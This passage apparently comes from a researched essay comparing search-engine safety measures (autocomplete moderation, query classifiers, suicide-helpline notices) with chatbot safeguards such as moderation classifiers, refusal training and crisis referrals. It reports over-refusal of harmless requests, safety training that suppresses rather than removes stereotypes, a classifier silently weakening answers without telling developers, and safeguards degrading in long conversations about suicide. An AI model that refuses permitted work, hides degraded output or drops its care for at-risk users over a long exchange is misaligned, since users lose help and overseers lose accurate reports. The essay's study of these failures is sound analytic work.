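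In May 2026, a researcher said in the University of Hamburg's *To what extent does artificial intelligence discriminate?* that models such as ChatGPT, when asked about possible careers, rated speakers of Low German as less competent than speakers of standard German. The models also linked Low German speakers more often with words like "uneducated".

Neither project repeated the autocomplete prompts, so their results don't show whether refusal rates have changed since 2024. They do suggest that refusals alone can't keep stereotypes out of chatbot responses. A request for a story or career advice doesn't mention a stereotype, so the model has no reason to refuse it.

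### Did developers put legal risk first?

Leidinger and Rogers argue that LLM developers, like the search companies before them, addressed legal liability before social harm. Meta's safety training for Llama 2 covered criminal activity, hateful and harmful activity, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine and law. Technical reports on the newer models seldom discussed bias. HELM, a widely used collection of model tests, had only one bias test, and none of the major collections covered stereotyping.

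This is good evidence that developers neglected to test for stereotypes, but weaker evidence of why they did. Meta's "hateful and harmful" category included discrimination, and OpenAI's list for ChatGPT put hate first. It is also hard to see what lawsuit Meta would have avoided by having Llama 2 refuse so many harmless openings about social groups.

The record from search is also mixed. CASS noted that in May 2013 a German court told Google to make sure its suggestions were not offensive or defamatory. But defamation law mainly protects individuals, and Baker and Potts were concerned with whole groups. Google removed the suggestion "are jews evil" after a newspaper complained. A week later, when hate sites appeared in its results for a query about the Holocaust, it told Fortune (2016) that it removed results only in limited cases, such as illegal content. Bad publicity could be enough to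 remove a suggestion, while legality mattered a good deal in decisions about results.

In an interview with Angwin, a journalist at The Markup, Noble similarly said that reporters and scholars were doing these companies' ethical work for free. I think publicity explains more than legal risk does, but it does not explain everything. The article that criticized "are jews evil" also criticized "are muslims bad."

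### Hiding a stereotype or answering it

The main objection to suppressing a suggestion is that it hides the stereotype without correcting it. In 2013 Nic Subtirelu, a linguistics student, searched for "why do black people have big lips" and followed the links. Some led to white supremacist or misogynist ideas, but most of the pages tried to answer the question honestly, and they often challenged its assumptions, for instance by pointing out that it treats European features as normal. Subtirelu suggested that critics of racism write pages that such questions would bring up. This was one person's informal check, but it suggests that a search based on a stereotype can lead to useful answers, and that suppressing the suggestion makes them a little harder to find.

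The usual reply is that autocomplete promotes content, whereas search results only list it. Cadwalladr had not thought to ask whether Jews were evil until Google suggested the question. Google prefers to call its suggestions "predictions", but AlgorithmWatch's *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation* reports that marketing specialists expect them to influence users and advise websites to create a page for each one. *Users' Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (Jhaver, 2026) also reports evidence that repeated exposure to biased suggestions shifts people's attitudes toward the bias.

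For a search box, the reply seems stronger than the objection, because a suggestion has no room for a rebuttal and anyone who wants to ask the question can still type it.

Unlike autocomplete, a chatbot can answer a question. If a user types "Why are Asian people so good at math?" in full, the user has introduced the stereotype, and refusing to answer wastes a chance to explain what is wrong with it. But if the model completes a half-written question with a stereotype, the model has introduced it, and the case against autocomplete applies. Even then, some models challenged the stereotype they had produced. Llama 2 completed one prompt with a question about gay people destroying family values and then called the question ridiculous.

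The evidence for the objection is also stronger for language models than it was for search. When the researchers took away the chat template, the stereotypes came back, so the training had taught the models when to suppress them but had not removed them.

Users seem to want some moderation of suggestions, as long as it is visible to them. The 20 people Jhaver interviewed broadly agreed that search engines should remove plainly inappropriate suggestions, but they struggled to say where to draw the line. Many wanted explanations for removals and personal filters. They also valued the option to report a suggestion, though all 20 said it was hard to find. Baker and Potts had proposed this option in 2013, and Google had added it by 2017.

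## Did query classifiers become the filters around chatbots?

Withholding a suggestion doesn't stop a user from submitting the question, so search engines also used query classifiers to decide how to treat submitted questions. A company that runs a chatbot has to make the same decision before the chatbot replies.

To build a query classifier, a company collects example queries, and people or software label them by category. A model trained on these examples gives each new query a score for each category, usually between 0 and 1. The company then picks a threshold score and the action the system takes when a query reaches it.

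A classifier might score the earlier query "how much ibuprofen is too much" at 0.97 for health and 0.15 for self-harm (the numbers are invented). The health score is high enough for the ranking software to favor authoritative pages. The self-harm score is too low to bring up a crisis notice, but if the user added "I can't go on", it might jump to 0.9 and a helpline would appear. The engine might also filter the results of a sexually explicit query, or withhold the answer box from a query that tends to attract poor material, but it takes no such action on most queries.

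Lowering the self-harm threshold to 0.1 would show the helpline to more people in danger, but also to many people who only have headaches. Where to set it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An unneeded helpline box does little harm, so a company can show one on weak evidence, but it needs stronger evidence before it withholds something from the user.

### What Bing kept from search

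Microsoft left the clearest record of query classifiers moving into an LLM product. In February 2023 it added a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), Bing's classifiers and content filters applied to "all search results and relevant features", and the company designed additional ones for features such as chat. A classifier could flag a search query, a chat prompt or the text the model generated.

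Microsoft carried classifiers over directly from search to chat, but described this only in outline. It did not list the classifiers, say which of the older ones also checked the chat, or publish their error rates.

When a classifier flagged something, Bing could withhold the generated text, steer the user to a different topic, or send the user to ordinary search results. Withholding the text served the same purpose as withholding an answer box. Sending the user to search results preserved the page of links, which Bing could do only because it already had a search engine. ChatGPT could not search the web when it came out, so it lacked this option. Steering users to another topic loosely resembled Bing's earlier use of autocomplete to lead people away from searches for child sexual abuse material, but Microsoft did not connect the two.

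Bing also capped the number of turns (one question and one reply each) in a chat session, whether or not a classifier had flagged anything. During the preview, Microsoft had found that very long sessions could make the chatbot repetitive or unhelpful, or change its tone in unintended ways. A search engine had little need for such a cap because it started afresh with each page of results. Microsoft's *The basics of Copilot in Bing* (2024), published after the company renamed the product, described the classifiers in almost the same words and still listed the three actions and the cap.

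Microsoft also reused Bing's testing system and user feedback tools for the chatbot, and expanded the page for reporting concerns to cover generated text. But it needed a new way to test conversations, since a harmful exchange can develop over several turns. Its staff wrote templates for conversations that might become harmful, and a software agent played the user. GPT-4 then labeled the results, following guidelines adapted from those used by human experts. The staff revised these guidelines until GPT-4 and the human labelers largely agreed.

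Bing was still classifying queries three years later. Its *Keeping Trusted Content Visible in an AI-Powered Search World*, from May 2026, lists "risk detection at the query level" first among its protections. If a query suggests that the user is in danger or may create a risk, Bing can show a box with guidance and helplines above the results. It recently added one for people whose intimate images were released without their consent. Bing also applies the strictest SafeSearch setting by default to users it identifies as under 18, and when it filters something, a banner explains why. These actions have changed little since before chatbots. Bing gave no figures for how often its risk detection is right.

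### Filters that LLM developers built

OpenAI did not have a search engine of its own in 2022, when *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* described the classifier the company used to moderate its language models. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained the classifier to score text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with separate scores for the most severe forms of the first three. It can check both what a user types and what a model writes. *Digital Guardians* (2025) explains that by 2024 OpenAI's public version covered eleven categories and returned a score and a true-or-false flag for each. A developer who disagrees with a flag can apply a different threshold to the score.

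The team's main difficulty was finding enough harmful examples to learn from. In a sample of real prompts, only 0.04 percent involved self-harm and 0.017 percent contained hateful threats. OpenAI therefore ran its latest classifier over a large volume of text and chose three groups for people to label: a random sample, text with high scores, and text with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. This method found up to 22 times as many harmful examples. Pinterest had faced the same shortage with drug queries and used neighboring searches to overcome it.

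Early versions of OpenAI's classifier labeled the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The developers added 69,000 artificial examples to teach it that neither a group's name nor a negative word is enough to make a sentence hateful. The examples paired negative words such as "selfish" with the names of social groups to make hateful sentences, and with objects such as "black blanket" to make harmless ones. The classifier's score rose from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect, on a measure that combines how much hateful text it finds with how often its flags are right. Google Instant had treated "lesbian" in much the same way in 2010, so replacing a list with a trained model had not removed the problem.

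Meta's Llama Guard, released in late 2023, is itself a language model. A developer lists the forbidden categories in its instructions, and the model labels each prompt or reply as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, names the category. Rules are easier to change this way because the developer can edit the text before deciding whether the model needs more training.

Anthropic also starts from written rules for its Constitutional Classifiers, which it introduced in 2025 and which focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The rules might allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making a chemical weapon. A language model generates artificial examples from the rules, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these examples.

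Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a newer version with two stages. The first is a probe, a check that takes little computation and uses the numbers that Claude, Anthropic's model, computes internally as it processes each exchange. If the probe flags an exchange, a stronger classifier examines the request and the reply together. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each one triggers only this second check, not a refusal. The first version increased computation by 23.7 percent, and the new one increases it by about 1 percent.

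On present evidence, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic reinvented the query classifier when they built their filters. Like a query classifier, each filter sorts text into categories and triggers an action, but no published document ties the filters to search. In introducing OpenAI's classifier, Markov and colleagues name as forerunners a tool for moderating online comments and the systems that YouTube and Reddit use. The classifier may therefore owe more to social media than to search.

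### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very accurate classifier can be wrong about nearly everything it flags if harmful requests are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives one billion requests and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, which is somewhat rarer than hateful threats were in OpenAI's sample. Suppose also that the classifier catches 99 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones.

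- Of the 100,000 harmful requests, it flags 99,000 and misses 1,000.
- Of the 999,900,000 harmless requests, it flags 9,999,000.

The share of flags that are right is therefore

99,000 / (99,000 + 9,999,000) ≈ 1%

Catching every harmful request would barely change this, because it would add only 1,000 correct flags to about 10 million false ones. Reducing false alarms helps much more. The next table varies only the false-alarm rate. Anthropic reported the two lower rates for its classifiers.

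| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | False flags per billion requests | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (invented) | 10 million | 1% |
| 0.38% (first Constitutional Classifiers) | 3.8 million | 2.5% |
| 0.05% (newer version) | 0.5 million | 17% |

The 0.38 percent figure is uncertain. It amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that the increase was not statistically significant. The 0.05 percent figure comes from a month of real use with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the newer version, gives it as the refusal rate on all traffic, so it may include some correct refusals. Requests for help with weapons are probably much rarer than 1 in 10,000, in which case an even smaller share of flags would be correct.

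The calculation also shows why a second stage is appealing. In the first row of the table, about 1 in 100 flagged requests is harmful, compared with 1 in 10,000 of all requests before the check. If a second classifier with the same error rates examined only the flagged requests, about half of its flags would be right. That assumes the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, but in practice they will often misclassify the same requests.

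### How cautious to be

A company can also choose to accept many false alarms. In mid-2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked, because the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. Flagged requests went to a less capable model as a fallback. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company gave the classifier a safety margin by deliberately having it block some requests that were very likely harmless. Anthropic judged the frustration worthwhile because a single missed request could be catastrophic and the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months.

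In June 2026 a tester publishing as seconds0 gave 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, and the classifier blocked 43 of them. It blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology but only 11 of the 15 on virology, which was presumably closer to Anthropic's concerns. It blocked none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The test was small and leaned toward biology and medicine, so its 36 percent rate does not apply to ordinary use. Tech Jack Solutions reported that Anthropic's early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

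By August, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to exempt more harmless uses and retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through, while professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still goes to the weaker model. In cybersecurity, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for the next version, Fable 5.1, and acknowledged that this would still block some harmless uses.

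An adult who finds SafeSearch too strict can turn it off, but a biologist blocked by Fable has to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, and that Fable carries the strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

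### What a false flag costs

When a classifier wrongly flags a query, a search user usually still has the links, but a chat user may get nothing and can be interrupted after an hour of work. The user may also have trouble finding out what went wrong. Tech Jack Solutions reported that before June 11, 2026, Fable 5's classifier made the model less effective on flagged queries without notifying developers, who could have mistaken the result for the model's best work.

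Falling back to a weaker model makes a mistaken block less harmful, much as Bing's redirection to search results did, because the user still gets something. But a chatbot's filter also has more material to misjudge. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the checks on Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, cover files, search results and connected tools as well as the user's request, and that any of these can cause a fallback. A user can therefore lose an answer because of something another person wrote, as happened with ChatGPT's list of blocked names.

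Raising the threshold would reduce these mistakes, but missing a harmful request can also do more damage in a chat than in a search. A chatbot can pull scattered information together, adapt it to the user's situation and answer follow-up questions, while a search engine can only point to existing pages. Developers have therefore put much work into making classifiers more accurate, and have also tried to change how the model itself responds.

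### Refusals trained into the model

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. They show a model examples of such requests followed by refusals, then reward it for declining them and answering others. The trained model decides whether to refuse as it writes the reply, so staff have no separate score to inspect or threshold to adjust. Search engines could filter a page or withhold an answer box, but their ranking software had not learned to refuse questions.

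This training can lead to over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests. Researchers measure it by asking questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and counting the refusals. China's 2024 requirements for chatbots include a similar test.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI had trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to want. OpenAI came to think that this gave the models too few ways to respond, because many requests have both harmless and harmful uses. A question about how car thieves work might come from a thief, a novelist or someone buying a car alarm. Refusing to answer fails the novelist and the buyer, but a detailed answer may help the thief.

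Under the new method, OpenAI's model chooses among three kinds of reply. It answers harmless questions directly. If a subject is sensitive but not forbidden, it gives a "safe completion", which stays general and leaves out operational detail. It answers the car-thief question with a broad overview of well-known methods. If it cannot safely give even partial help, it refuses, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative. It also refuses if the user states an intention to cause harm, even if the information is general enough that it would otherwise provide it.

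During training, one model scores each reply for helpfulness and another scores it for safety, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1, while a general answer with useful warnings might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. These numbers are invented, but they show why a model trained this way learns to give the most helpful reply that is still safe. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal.

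Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5, trained with safe completions, gave safe replies more often than the older o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse. The difference was 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also compared a pair that differed only in safety training. In that pair, safe completions improved safety on ambiguous prompts, reduced it slightly on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, and left it about the same on the rest.

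In the same experiment, the helpfulness scores of replies to malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Some of this gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal 1 and a reply that offers safety education without doing the task 2. A model could therefore gain a point by adding safety education to its refusals.

The human ratings are more convincing, because the reviewers used their own judgment instead of OpenAI's policy. They compared replies to 2,000 prompts and rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87 percent for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent. OpenAI ran the study on its own models, but the ratings are still fairly good evidence that a company can reduce bare refusals without making its replies more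 dangerous.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work on replies that explain a refusal or offer a safer alternative. Search engines had long had options between answering in full and refusing, such as adding a notice or dropping the answer box while keeping the links. Refusal training left chatbots with only those two extremes, and safe completions restored some of the options in between. OpenAI's paper presents the method as an improvement on earlier model training and does not mention search, so this too looks like a reinvention.

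### From listed reasons to judgment

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI once intended it to cover "all the reasons" a model should refuse, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. In October 2026, the company rebuilt the document on five values. The foundation is being faithful to what people intend, and the other four are minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Minimizing harm now means respecting firm limits and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

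This moves further from the query classifier, which can act only on categories defined in advance. But the change is limited. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found that the absolute prohibitions and the basic order of whose instructions take priority had not changed. Mowshowitz considered the two versions similar in practice and still saw the new one as a set of rules for action. Most of the detailed guidance that OpenAI removed concerned style, not safety. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI also acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

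## Do people in crisis still get pointed to help?

A filter can keep a chatbot from answering a dangerous request, but a person in danger also needs to know where to find help. Google began adding emergency numbers to search results in autumn 2009. *Helping you find emergency information when you need it* (2010) explains that a mother in the US had written to say she struggled to find the number for poison control after her daughter swallowed something, so the company put the national number at the top of the results for relevant searches. Employees who had been personally affected by suicide then proposed a similar notice. In April 2010 Google began showing US users the number of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, and in November it introduced some form of emergency notice in 13 more countries.

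After contacting the Lifeline, Google's staff chose which searches would bring up its number. They wanted searches that signaled an immediate crisis rather than general interest in suicide. *Google 'Suicide' Search Feature Offers Lifeline* (Heussner, 2010) found that this left gaps. One way of saying that the searcher wanted to die brought up the number, but another with much the same meaning did not.

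### How often the notice appeared

Google kept its rules for triggering the notice private, so communication researchers Mario Haim, Florian Arendt and Sebastian Scherr worked them out using software that imitates a person searching. A later version opens a fresh browser, types a search slowly, scrolls through the results and records whether the notice appears.

Haim, Arendt and Scherr (2017), in *Abyss or shelter?*, ran the first of these audits in Germany. They compared harmful searches, for ways to end one's life, with help-seeking searches, for ways to cope with suicidal thoughts. The helpline notice appeared for 25 percent of the harmful searches but only 11 percent of the help-seeking ones.

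In *Optimizing Online Suicide Prevention*, Arendt and Scherr argued that Google should show its suicide-prevention notice much more readily, especially at times of higher risk, because an unneeded notice does far less harm than a missed one. In US data, searches related to one kind of suicide attempt peaked in spring, on Sundays and Mondays, and on New Year's Day, when attempts of that kind also peak.

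These percentages are based on a list of searches the researchers compiled. They do not show how many people in crisis saw the notice, because some searches are far more common than others.

News of a celebrity's suicide can lead to imitation, so a helpline notice matters more than usual in searches about these deaths. In April 2019, Arendt, Haim and Scherr ran 137,937 Google searches in German from four countries for *Investigating Google's suicide-prevention efforts in celebrity suicides using agent-based testing*. In Germany, the word for suicide alone brought up the notice about half the time. When the researchers added the name of a celebrity who had died by suicide, the notice never appeared.

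Late that year, Haim, Scherr and Arendt ran a similar test in the US with 215,999 searches (*How search engines may help reduce drug-related suicides*).

| Search | Number of searches | Notice appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful search alone | 24,583 | 99.7% |
| Harmful search plus an unrelated word | 24,403 | 52.4% |
| Harmful search plus a drug name | 73,029 | 24.6% |
| Drug name alone | 70,253 | 0% |
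| Unrelated word alone | 23,731 | 0% |

The rate for harmful searches with a drug name varied widely among the 20 drugs tested. It was 91 percent for one drug and zero for another, over more than 24,000 searches. The researchers ran extra searches for two of the drugs, including the one that scored zero, but this did not distort the average much. The other 18 averaged about 27 percent.

The US figures are harder to explain with a simple keyword list, which is what Arendt and colleagues had inferred from the celebrity result that Google used. When a search included an unrelated extra word, the notice still appeared about half the time, and when the extra word was a drug name, it depended on the drug. If Google had looked for a listed phrase anywhere in a search, an extra word would have changed nothing, and if it had required the whole search to match, an extra word would have removed the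 notice every time.

Google may have had a longer list that included some combinations and not others, or a classifier that weighed all the words together. A classifier could have learned that most people who search for suicide along with a celebrity or a drug are following the news. Even if that's true, relying on that pattern would fail the people most at risk, because someone who adds a drug name to a harmful search gives more reason for concern than someone who leaves it out.

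Hardly anyone in crisis would add "tractor" to a search, so the result for unrelated words is less worrying than it looks. It mainly shows how easily a change in wording could make the detection fail.

By March 2021, plain searches brought up the notice much more often. For *Algorithms without frontiers?*, Scherr, Arendt and Haim ran 1.6 million searches in 17 countries. In US English, harmful searches now brought up the notice every time, and in Germany the rate had risen from about 22 percent in 2017 to about 90 percent. Help-seeking searches in US English brought it up only 68 percent of the time.

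Language made a larger difference. The notice appeared for only 25 percent of help-seeking searches made in Spanish from the US. In India, it appeared for all harmful searches in English, 13 percent of those in Hindi and none in Telugu. The rates could also change quickly. In Canada, the notice appeared for 69 percent of help-seeking searches in English in mid-March and 37 percent about two weeks later.

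Borge, Cosgrove and colleagues used more varied wording that same month in *How Search Engines Handle Suicide Queries*. Some of their searches came from research on people who later went to the hospital for suicidal thoughts or behavior, and one expressed hopelessness without mentioning death. They ran 10 searches in English and 10 in Spanish on each of three search engines. A hotline appeared for 11 of the 20 on Google, 7 on Bing and 2 on DuckDuckGo. The sample is small, but it suggests that the near-perfect scores for plain English searches overstated how well Google recognized people in crisis.

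In March 2022 Google acknowledged that people in crisis search "in all kinds of ways" and that their need is not always obvious. It said that MUM, its latest AI model, would detect more of these searches by working out the intent behind them. Google extended this detection worldwide that October, according to its *Meeting global mental health needs, with technology's help*. The audits above all predate the change, so they cannot show how much it helped.

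### Did the notice change what people did?

There is little evidence on whether the notice helps the people who see it. In November 2010, Google wrote that the Lifeline had reported a 9 percent increase in legitimate calls since the notice appeared. The increase is encouraging, but without a comparison group, we can't tell whether calls would have risen anyway. Scherr and colleagues describe the evidence as anecdotal.

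*Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) examined what people searched for after seeing the notice. Yom-Tov worked at Microsoft Research, and the study used ten months of Bing searches from the US, the UK, Hong Kong and Taiwan, plus a smaller set of records covering both Bing and Google. Google showed the notice in all four places, but Bing did so only in the US and the UK, so the researchers could compare people who searched with and without it.

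The notice did no apparent harm and had no clear benefit. People using a search engine that showed it were no more likely to search later for prevention or for ways to end their lives. Of the people who clicked on the notice, 38.6 percent searched about suicide again, compared with 40.1 percent of those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is only weak evidence that the notice does nothing. The notice displays a phone number, so the people it helps most may call without clicking or searching again, and the study could not detect calls. In one of the statistical models, the effect of the notice was also hard to separate from other differences between the places, because Bing showed the notice in only two of the four. The standard error of that model's estimate was more than three times the estimate itself, so the notice could have had a sizable effect in either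 direction.

The ordinary search results seemed to matter more than the notice. People who saw a larger share of pages that discouraged suicide were more likely to search for prevention afterward, and no other measured factor predicted this. Of the people who clicked on the notice, 84 percent also clicked on other links.

Borge and colleagues argued that ranking harmful pages lower or removing them would probably do more good than displaying a hotline. In their searches, 7 percent of Google's results encouraged suicide or discussed ways to do it, compared with 22 percent of Bing's.

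*Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, a randomized trial, also suggests that a hotline notice is not enough for everyone. Many people engaged with a prevention ad even though a hotline notice had probably appeared above it. Many then called the national hotline from the page the ad linked to. They may have needed more than a phone number before they were ready to call.

### What voice assistants recognized

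Until June 2013, Siri did not offer the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline to users who made suicidal statements. It searched the web instead, and it took at least one statement literally and looked for a nearby place. *Apple's Siri Can Be First Call for Users Thinking of Suicide* (Stern, 2013) reported that Apple had changed Siri to name the Lifeline and offer to call it.

Two and a half years later, researchers at UC San Francisco and Stanford tested Siri, Google Now, Samsung's S Voice and Microsoft's Cortana. UCSF's *'Hey Siri, I’m Depressed'* (2016) reports that the study began when one of the researchers, Eleni Linos, tried two statements on an iPhone. Siri answered the one about suicide with the Lifeline number but did not understand "I was raped". The team then tested 68 phones with nine questions and statements about mental health, violence and physical health.

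Each assistant recognized some crises and missed others. When a user mentioned suicide, Siri and Google Now gave the Lifeline number, Cortana ran a web search, and S Voice replied with sympathy but no number. Only Cortana gave a hotline when a user reported being raped. None of the four gave a helpline for depression or domestic violence, and when a user reported being abused, Cortana could reply, "Are you now?" Siri offered to call emergency services for a heart attack, but also for a headache and a sore foot.

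One would expect this pattern if each company had written replies only for the crises its staff happened to think of. Apple had plainly thought about suicide by 2013, yet its assistant still could not recognize a report of rape in early 2016.

Voice assistants did even worse with addiction. In *Responses to addiction help-seeking from Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant, Cortana, and Bixby*, Nobles, Leas and colleagues (2020) put 70 requests for help with quitting to five assistants. Only two requests got answers that directed the user to treatment or a referral. Siri answered one request by suggesting a shop that sold the drug the user had asked for help quitting.

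### ChatGPT gave advice more often than a phone number

For *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Responses to Public Health Questions*, Ayers, Zhu and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 23 questions from the two voice-assistant studies, adding "can you help me?" to most of them. They did this on December 19, 2022, less than three weeks after ChatGPT's release, and started a new chat for each question. Two of the researchers independently judged each reply.

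ChatGPT responded to all 23 questions, and the researchers judged 21 of the replies to be based on evidence. It was far better than the voice assistants at recognizing what people were asking about. But it referred users to a specific service in only 5 replies, for 2 of the 14 questions about addiction, 2 of the 3 about violence, 1 of the 3 about mental health and none of the 3 about physical health, including the one about a heart attack.

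ChatGPT usually gave useful advice, which may have made it easier to leave out the phone number. Its reply to a smoker who wanted to quit recommended setting a date, finding support and trying nicotine replacement. This advice was sound, but the reply named no quitline, although the US has had a national one since 2004. The voice assistants could offer little except a referral or a search, so their failures were easier to notice.

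ChatGPT answered the suicide question with sympathy, the Lifeline's old ten-digit number and a suggested text service. *Suicide prevention resources on Google Search* (Merritt, 2022) had announced in July that Google's notice now showed 988, the new national number. The old number still worked, so the error did no great harm. But Google could update its notice by editing one entry, while ChatGPT had learned the number from text written before the change and could not look up the new one.

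The test carried over directly from voice assistants, because Ayers and colleagues copied the questions. The safeguard looks more like a reinvention, since OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a system that does the same job as Google's notice but does not mention search as a model. When someone expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT refers them to 988 in the US, to the charity Samaritans in the UK, and to a directory of helplines elsewhere. OpenAI trained the model to do this and also uses separate classifiers to block replies that break its rules, although it found that the classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

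A search engine shows its crisis notice above the results without changing them. In ChatGPT, the same model writes the referral and the rest of ChatGPT's responses, so anything that disrupts the model's safety training can affect both.

### What happens in long conversations

In August 2025 Maria and Matt Raine, a California couple, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. OpenAI told Gizmodo that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade".

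In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safety training should have prevented. Ayers and colleagues could not have found this problem because they started a new chat for every question.

OpenAI announced several changes over the next few months. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, it said it would add parental controls and send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply.

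In October OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so this came to over a million people a week. Even a low failure rate could therefore affect many people.

The Decoder reported that the share of suicide-related replies that met OpenAI's standards had risen from 77 to 91 percent. OpenAI also said its updated model was more than 95 percent reliable in long, difficult conversations. Outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 replies, but OpenAI chose the tests and set the standards.

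By May 2026 OpenAI was working on recognizing danger that shows only across several messages or chats. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company trained ChatGPT to connect the warning signs. For the rare cases where those signs are in earlier chats, a separate model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes that ChatGPT can consult if a serious concern arises. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and does not use them to personalize other replies.

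In OpenAI's tests, safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50 percent. When the warning signs were spread over several chats, safe replies improved by 39 percent with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. These gains are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not give the starting rates. They cannot come from the same test as the October figure, since a model that already gives safe replies 95 percent of the time cannot improve by half. The new tests were presumably harder, which suggests that the October test covered only some of the ways a long conversation can go wrong.

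The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained errors. An error could make ChatGPT's replies too cautious for someone who was not in danger, or not cautious enough for someone who was. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in how much users liked ordinary replies written with and without the summaries.

### Is this the added-word problem again?

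Some failures in long conversations resemble those Haim and colleagues found in search. In both cases, a system can detect a plain statement of danger but miss it when other text surrounds it. OpenAI's classifiers failed similarly when they rated a message as less serious than it was. The obvious remedy is better detection, which Google pursued in 2022.

In OpenAI's own example, however, ChatGPT had already recognized the danger and suggested a hotline before its behavior got worse, so a failure of detection does not explain the problem. Google's notice did not depend on earlier searches, so continued searching could not weaken it, although a user could keep it from appearing by wording the search differently.

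Because Google judged each search on its own, it could not use earlier searches to make sense of an ambiguous one. In the search audits, extra words in a query hid a danger that was plain without them. In the conversations that OpenAI studied in 2026, the final message could look harmless even though earlier ones revealed the danger, so a chatbot that read only the latest message would miss it. Long conversations therefore pose partly the same problem as search, but they also require a system to remember what it has noticed and keep acting on it.

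Developers could apply the lesson from search by keeping the crisis notice separate from the model. A classifier could read the whole conversation and display a helpline in a fixed box, whatever the model wrote. The box would not weaken as the model's training did, and staff could correct a phone number in minutes. It would still depend on good detection, and it would not stop the model from writing something dangerous underneath. This second limitation seems serious, because Cheng and Yom-Tov found that most people kept reading after they clicked on the notice.

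The old argument that false alarms do almost no harm is also weaker in a chat. A searcher can scroll past a helpline box, but someone who has just confided in a chatbot may take a standard helpline message as a sign that the conversation is over, especially if it appears repeatedly. This is a reason to word the referral carefully and continue the conversation, but not to omit the referral.

### When the law requires a referral

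Google added its notices voluntarily, but in October 2025 California passed a law, SB 243, that makes referrals compulsory for companion chatbots, which can sustain a humanlike relationship with a user. A company that offers one must refer users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. It must also publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals it made.

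The number of referrals will be hard to interpret on its own. A high number could mean that a company detects danger well or that many of its users are in distress, and it leaves out people who needed a referral but did not get one. Haim and colleagues could measure missed cases because they knew what they had typed into Google. To do the same for chatbots, testers would have to simulate whole conversations and read what the chatbot writes after the referral, because a chatbot that gives a helpline number and later gives dangerous advice would still be counted as having made a referral.

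## Why did answer boxes fail, and did AI summaries repeat the failures?

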